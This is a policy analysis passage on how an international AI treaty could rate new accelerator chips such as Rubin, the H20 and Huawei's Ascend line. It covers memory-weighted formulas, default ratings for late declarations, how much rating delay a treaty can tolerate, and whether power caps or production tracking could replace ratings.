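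Adding memory to the formula would make evasion harder, but a poorly chosen formula could overrate some chips. Suppose a chip were rated by its TPP or its memory speed, whichever was higher relative to the H100's. The H20 would rise from 0.15 to 1.2 H100-equivalents, which is closer to its value for running finished models. But the Groq 3 LPU has a memory speed of 150 terabytes per second, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years*. It would count as 45 H100s instead of 0.62, although it has only half a gigabyte of that memory.

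Using the amount of memory instead would solve the problem with the Groq chip but create one for China. The H20 would again count as 1.2. Huawei's 950DT has 144 gigabytes to the H100's 80, so it would rise from 0.51 to 1.8, while Rubin would stay at 8.8. Huawei chips would use up more than three times as much of China's allowance, and Beijing would probably reject the treaty.

A weaker version might be acceptable. The treaty could say that no chip may count for less than a quarter of its memory ratio:

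| Chip | By TPP | By amount of memory | A quarter of the memory value | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.51 | 1.8 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Groq 3 LPU | 0.62 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.62 |
| Rubin | 8.8 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 8.8 |

Only the H20's rating changes. A state with an allowance of one million H100-equivalents could install 3.3 million H20s instead of 6.7 million. This reduces the loophole but doesn't close it. The quarter was chosen to fit these four chips, so a future chip might need a different fraction.

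If a chip is still rated too low, the treaty could allow a temporary order like the one in steroid law. The office would publish a higher value with 30 days' notice, and the value would expire after twelve months unless the members had agreed on a new formula. To prevent abuse, the treaty could limit the increase and require the office to show, using a test it had already published, that the chip does more work than its rating implies.

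### Which rule for which chip?

A treaty can use several defaults for an unrated chip, depending on what the maker's state has done, but no chip large enough to matter should count as zero. The formula should apply when the state has sent a complete declaration. The high value should apply when the declaration is missing or the state has not supplied test chips on time. A ban makes sense only as a last step, for instance when a state has refused a test for 180 days.

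If the United States declared its Rubins on time, the cluster would count as 442,000 H100-equivalents and all 50,000 chips could run. If it declared them late, the cluster would count as 632,000, and about 10,400 chips would have to stay off until it did. If it refused to let anyone test them, all 50,000 would have to stop running after 180 days. China could not trigger either penalty by withholding a vote, and the United States could end either one by declaring the chips or allowing the tests.

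## How much delay can a metric bear before it loses force?

A good default rule limits the damage from a late rating, but the parties still have to decide how late a rating may be. A metric loses force when it no longer constrains what states do. Officials could check for this in three ways:

- The computing power missing from the official total is larger than the error the parties agreed to accept.
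- A state can build a cluster that the treaty forbids out of unrated chips.
- Makers can design products to sell during the gap.

Each test gives its own deadline, and a treaty can pass one and fail another.

### How large an error would the parties accept?

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could live with, not figures from technical experts. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Daley expects a similar argument over how large an undeclared AI training run monitors must be able to detect, and how quickly.

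Researchers who write about AI agreements tend to state the margin in chips, not as a percentage. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, aim to oversee any use of thousands of AI chips for several months. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that monitors could find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 if a state worked to conceal them.

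Koopmanschap and Barten also cite figures that could help the parties choose a percentage limit for rating error. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, leaving 4.5 million, or 22%, untraced. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but about a million of those, or 5% of the world total. If inspectors did no better, the parties would gain little by insisting on a rating error far below 5%. A 20% error would be almost as large as the share Epoch AI has not traced.

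### From an accepted error to a deadline

The formula for the share of the stock that shipped in the last L months also works in reverse. If u is the largest uncounted share the parties accept and T is the time the stock takes to double, then:

L = T × log2(1/(1 − u))

Suppose T is ten months and u is 10%. Then 1/(1 − u) is 1.11, its base-2 logarithm is 0.152, and L is 1.5 months. The table gives L in months for other values.

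| Doubling time | 5% uncounted | 10% uncounted | 20% uncounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 9 months (current estimate) | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 10 months | 0.7 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 36 months | 2.7 | 5.5 | 11.6 |

L is the longest acceptable unrated period, so the procedure can take longer than L if the office starts before the chip ships. At current growth and with a 10% margin, an office that started when each chip was announced could have spent 18 months rating Rubin but only five to seven months rating the Ascend 950PR. All the treaty procedures examined earlier took at least nine months.

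The formula is stricter than it needs to be, because it treats every recently shipped chip as unrated. In Epoch AI's sales data, chip models that first shipped within the previous three months made up 1% to 7% of the stock, and those that first shipped within the previous six months made up 13%. With a 10% margin, the real limit is therefore probably between three and six months from first shipment, rather than six weeks.

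How much delay a metric can bear also depends on how much growth the treaty permits. A reporting agreement, under which states declare their chips but may buy as many as they like, would leave the doubling time near nine months. If every chip shipped during a six-month delay went uncounted, up to 37% of the stock would be missing from the count. Under a treaty that slowed growth to one doubling every 36 months, up to 11% would be missing after the same delay.

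The 36-month row overstates the acceptable delay because it ignores replacements. Owners who scrap old chips have to buy new ones to maintain the same computing power. This hardly matters at current growth, but if the stock doubles every 36 months and chips last four years, replacements reduce the acceptable delay at 10% from 5.5 months to 3.2.

A freeze that allowed owners to replace chips but not to add computing power could bear a slightly longer delay. With a four-year chip life, owners would replace about 2% of the stock each month, so the uncounted share would reach 10% after 4.8 months. A freeze that allowed no new chips would need no deadline for rating them.

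The fastest drug listing took nine months. If an office matched that and started at the announcement, a chip with as little notice as the 950PR would be unrated for three to five months after release. That delay would be about right for a freeze with replacements, but two to four times what the formula allows under a reporting agreement.

Officials can extend the deadline by giving unrated chips an estimated value. If e is the share of a new chip's computing power that the estimate misses, the formula becomes:

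L = T × log2(1/(1 − u/e))

Rating Rubin as a Blackwell Ultra understates its computing power by 57%. At current growth and with a 10% margin, this allows a delay of 2.5 months, compared with 1.4 months if the chip is not counted. If every provisional rating is within 10% of the true value (e no larger than u), no state's total can be more than 10% wrong, so the final rating has no deadline. A roughly correct provisional rating therefore helps more than a faster final test.

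A percentage may be the wrong measure, however. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the total. On the earlier estimate of 45 million H100-equivalents in October 2026, a 10% error is 4.5 million, enough for 45 clusters of 100,000. If the parties wanted to miss no more than 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, the acceptable delay would be less than a day, because chipmakers ship more than that every day.

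No rating office could work that fast, but one probably would not need to. An unrated chip in a declared building is much less dangerous than a chip whose location nobody knows, because inspectors can visit the building, count the chips and see whether they are running. The absolute standard makes more sense for hidden chips, but faster ratings would not help inspectors find those.

### Could a state build a forbidden cluster from unrated chips?

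A small number of unrated chips can matter if they let someone carry out a forbidden training run. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans runs above 10²⁴ operations. By their calculations, the time a cluster needs to reach that total is:

days = 11,691 ÷ H100-equivalents

A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents takes less than three hours, a cluster of 1,000 takes 11.7 days, and a cluster of 16, the largest the draft leaves unmonitored, takes two years.

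Scher and colleagues set their deadlines for finding existing clusters in much the same way. Authorities would have to register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day of the agreement, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. Each deadline is about how long the smallest clusters in its group would need to finish a forbidden run, although larger ones could finish sooner. If officials mistakenly counted 120 Rubins as 120 H100s, they would allow 100 days, instead of the correct 10, to register a cluster that could finish the run in 11.

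The same formula gives a deadline for ratings. Sixteen Rubins, each counted as one H100, would pass as a legal unmonitored cluster but have the computing power of 142 H100s. They would reach 10²⁴ operations in 83 days, so the rating would have to arrive before then. Daley writes of monitoring in general that a system "provides information, not a warning" if it detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

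The draft's separate memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes helps here. At 288 gigabytes per chip, only four Rubins fit under it, and they would need about 11 months to complete the run. In this case, the memory limit extends the deadline by eight months.

Other proposals can tolerate much longer delays. In the comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten, Anthony Aguirre's proposal requires a licence for clusters above 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 1,000 H100s at 16 bits, and bans training runs above 10²⁷ operations. A cluster just under the licensing limit, running at half speed, would need about 63 years to complete a forbidden run. If its chips were 8.8 times as fast as officials believed, it would still need about seven years. A one-year rating delay would therefore make little difference to that limit. The tradeoff is that Aguirre's proposal permits training runs a thousand times larger than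 those allowed in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

A state might also break the agreement openly, or try to build a large new site before others could react. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt site allows 12 months. At Nvidia's ratio of 40,000 Rubins per 100 megawatts, a gigawatt site would hold 400,000 Rubins, or about 3.5 million H100-equivalents. If rating a new chip took more than four months from first shipment, a state could plan, build and fill a data centre with it before officials had agreed on its value.

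The acceptable delay is shorter when the rivals are closely matched. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in AI development between a leader and a follower that is six months behind. In its main example, a follower that broke the agreement would need 12 months to catch up. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

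In the model's baseline, an agreement between such near equals cannot start. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could start as long as catching up took at least 3.45 months, which leaves a margin of about one month. If a late rating let the follower begin its breakout unnoticed, a delay of more than a month would use up that margin. This is a worst case, because inspectors who watched thousands of unrated chips arrive would have some warning even without an exact number.

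### Equal delays, unequal effects

The same rating delay leaves far more American computing power uncounted than Chinese, for the same number of chips. 100,000 unrated Rubins are about 0.9 million H100-equivalents at a rating of 8.8, or 1.3 million if rated by Nvidia's highest advertised speed. The same number of Ascend 960PRs is about 0.2 million. If both chips shipped at the same rate, a one-month delay in rating Rubin would leave as much computing power uncounted as a 4.4-month delay for the 960PR.

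If nobody applied the memory limit during a six-month delay, 16 Rubins could complete two training runs that the draft by Scher and colleagues forbids. Sixteen 960PRs would be about halfway through one, even if they could train at their full 4-bit speed.

The comparison reverses if we measure the chips against each country's own stock. If the United States has about 72% of the world's 45 million H100-equivalents and China about 10%, then 100,000 Rubins are 2.7% of the American stock, while 100,000 960PRs are 4.5% of the Chinese stock. Washington could therefore correctly argue that a late Huawei rating distorts China's total more than a late Nvidia rating distorts the American total, and Beijing could correctly answer that the late Nvidia rating hides four times as much computing power.

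A deadline in months favours whichever country has the faster chips or ships more of them. The treaty could instead limit the computing power each state may install in chips of an unrated model. Under a limit of 200,000 H100-equivalents, based on declared speeds, the United States could install about 22,600 Rubins and China about 99,000 960PRs before the rating took effect. Each would gain the same computing power. Nvidia would reach the limit much sooner, probably within weeks, so the United States would have more reason to send its declaration and samples early.

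The United States might object that 200,000 H100-equivalents is less than 1% of its stock but more than 4% of China's. Setting the limit as a percentage of each country's allowance would answer that objection, but it would let the United States install more unrated computing power than China if the US allowance were larger.

### How quickly can makers use the gap?

Nvidia has adapted its chips to new limits in about a month. The public learned of the A800 31 days after the American rule of October 2022, and of the H20 23 days after the rule of October 2023. Nvidia may have started work before the rules appeared, and customers could not order the H20 until early 2024. One to three months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the time needed to adapt an existing design, though it rests on two cases from one company.

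Suppose unrated chips do not count toward a state's limit and each rating takes six months from first shipment. If a maker released a modified version every three months, two versions would be unrated at any time, and the maker could sell only those. No chip would then count toward the limit when it was sold, even though the office rated every version on schedule. To prevent this, the office would have to finish each rating before the maker could release the next version, which means within one to three months.

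Makers would have less reason to do this if it drove away customers. A company building a cluster of 50,000 chips probably wants them all to be identical, and each version needs testing and software support. But a state close to its limit might pay well for computing power that did not count toward it, and Nvidia has shown that it will make special versions for a large enough market.

The rule exempting changes of less than 5% would stop purely cosmetic versions, since these would keep the existing rating. To get a new file, a maker would have to change the speed or memory by more than that, which it could easily do by disabling part of the chip. The treaty could remove any gain from waiting for a new rating by having each slower version keep the original chip's rating until the office approved a lower one.

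When a company designs a chip around a weakness in the formula, as Nvidia did with the H20, the relevant delay is the time it takes to change the formula, and a faster office would not help. The American government took 517 days to restrict the H20, 22 times as long as Nvidia had needed to respond to the rule. A temporary correction with 30 days' notice would come close to Nvidia's pace, while waiting for a yearly meeting would give makers up to a year of sales.

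### Would limits on power make ratings unnecessary?

Some limits need no chip rating. A treaty could cap the electricity that AI data centres use, and an inspector with a meter could check compliance on the day a new chip arrived. Large sites are also hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s need about 10 megawatts, and a data centre of that size usually has cooling equipment that satellites can see.

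However, each new generation of chips does more work with the same power. At 10 megawatts per 10,000 chips, a cap of 100 megawatts would allow about 100,000 H100s. The same power runs 40,000 Rubins, which provide as much computing as about 354,000 H100s. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world's AI chips passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026 and needed over 10 gigawatts. If their owners replaced them all with Rubins, the same power would support more than twice as much computing.

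A register of electricity use would have missed much of the growth in OpenAI's computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that the company's power capacity rose 9.5-fold, from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose 16.5-fold, from 103,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

The difference between those figures implies that computing power per watt rose by about 30% a year. Under a fixed power cap, total computing power would then double roughly every 30 months, if owners replaced their chips fast enough. A power cap would therefore allow only slow growth, so a late rating would do less damage. With a 10% margin and no allowance for the extra replacements, the formula gives an acceptable delay of about 4.6 months. To hold computing power constant, the parties would have to lower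 the cap for each generation of chips, and they would need to know how fast the new chips were to set the size of each reduction.

Power readings also become less useful as sites get smaller. A cluster of 100 H100s draws about as much power as a mid-size commercial customer, of which there are millions. Even a 10-megawatt load could belong to a factory or a cryptocurrency mine. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American government count of 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that other power-hungry work in the same building would defeat checks based on a data centre's total power draw.

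Inspectors could learn more by comparing the power a cluster draws with the work its owner declares. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) explains that the energy per operation depends on the accelerator, its firmware and its cooling. Inspectors would first have to measure that energy for a new accelerator, so this check could also start late.

### Would limits on chip production or numbers work better?

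Tracking production avoids some of these problems, because very few companies can make the parts. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that leading accelerators use, and that TSMC dominates the packaging. Inspectors could record every chip at the factory and follow it to a declared building. Scher and colleagues would halt production at any factory where inspectors could not do this.

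With such a system, inspectors would never lose track of a chip because its rating was late. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that an evader would have little room to hide chips if the parties tracked a very large percentage of existing ones from the first day. Inspectors who knew where every chip was could also have the unrated ones switched off.

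This argument is convincing for a treaty that keeps all chips in monitored buildings and checks what they do, but much weaker for one that limits a country's total computing power. A limit of 100,000 new chips a year would allow 100,000 H100-equivalents if the chips were H100s and about 885,000 if they were Rubins. Makers would also have a reason to put more dies in each package. Counting dies instead of chips would remove that incentive, but each die could still get faster. China would have to admit inspectors to the factories that make its own accelerators, which may be harder to agree on than a rating.

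A different objection is that total computing power is too crude a measure, even when officials know it accurately. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that totals such as the number of operations in a training run reveal little about whether a state is following the rules. The essay calls for giving inspectors evidence of each job that the chips perform.

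Even then, inspectors would need to know how fast the chips are. One method Baker and colleagues describe is to check that the declared jobs add up to all the computing a data centre could have done. If inspectors believed a chip was half as fast as it was, its owner could declare jobs that appeared to fill the whole day and use the other half of its capacity in secret. Inspectors could use a provisional rating for this check, but they would miss the undeclared work if the rating were late or badly wrong.

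Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate of software progress, a 10% error in a rating matters about as much as one month of progress, and an error of a factor of two matters about as much as seven and a half months. If the draft's ban on AI research failed to slow this trend and training limits were reviewed only once a year, better software would weaken those limits more than a 10% rating error would.
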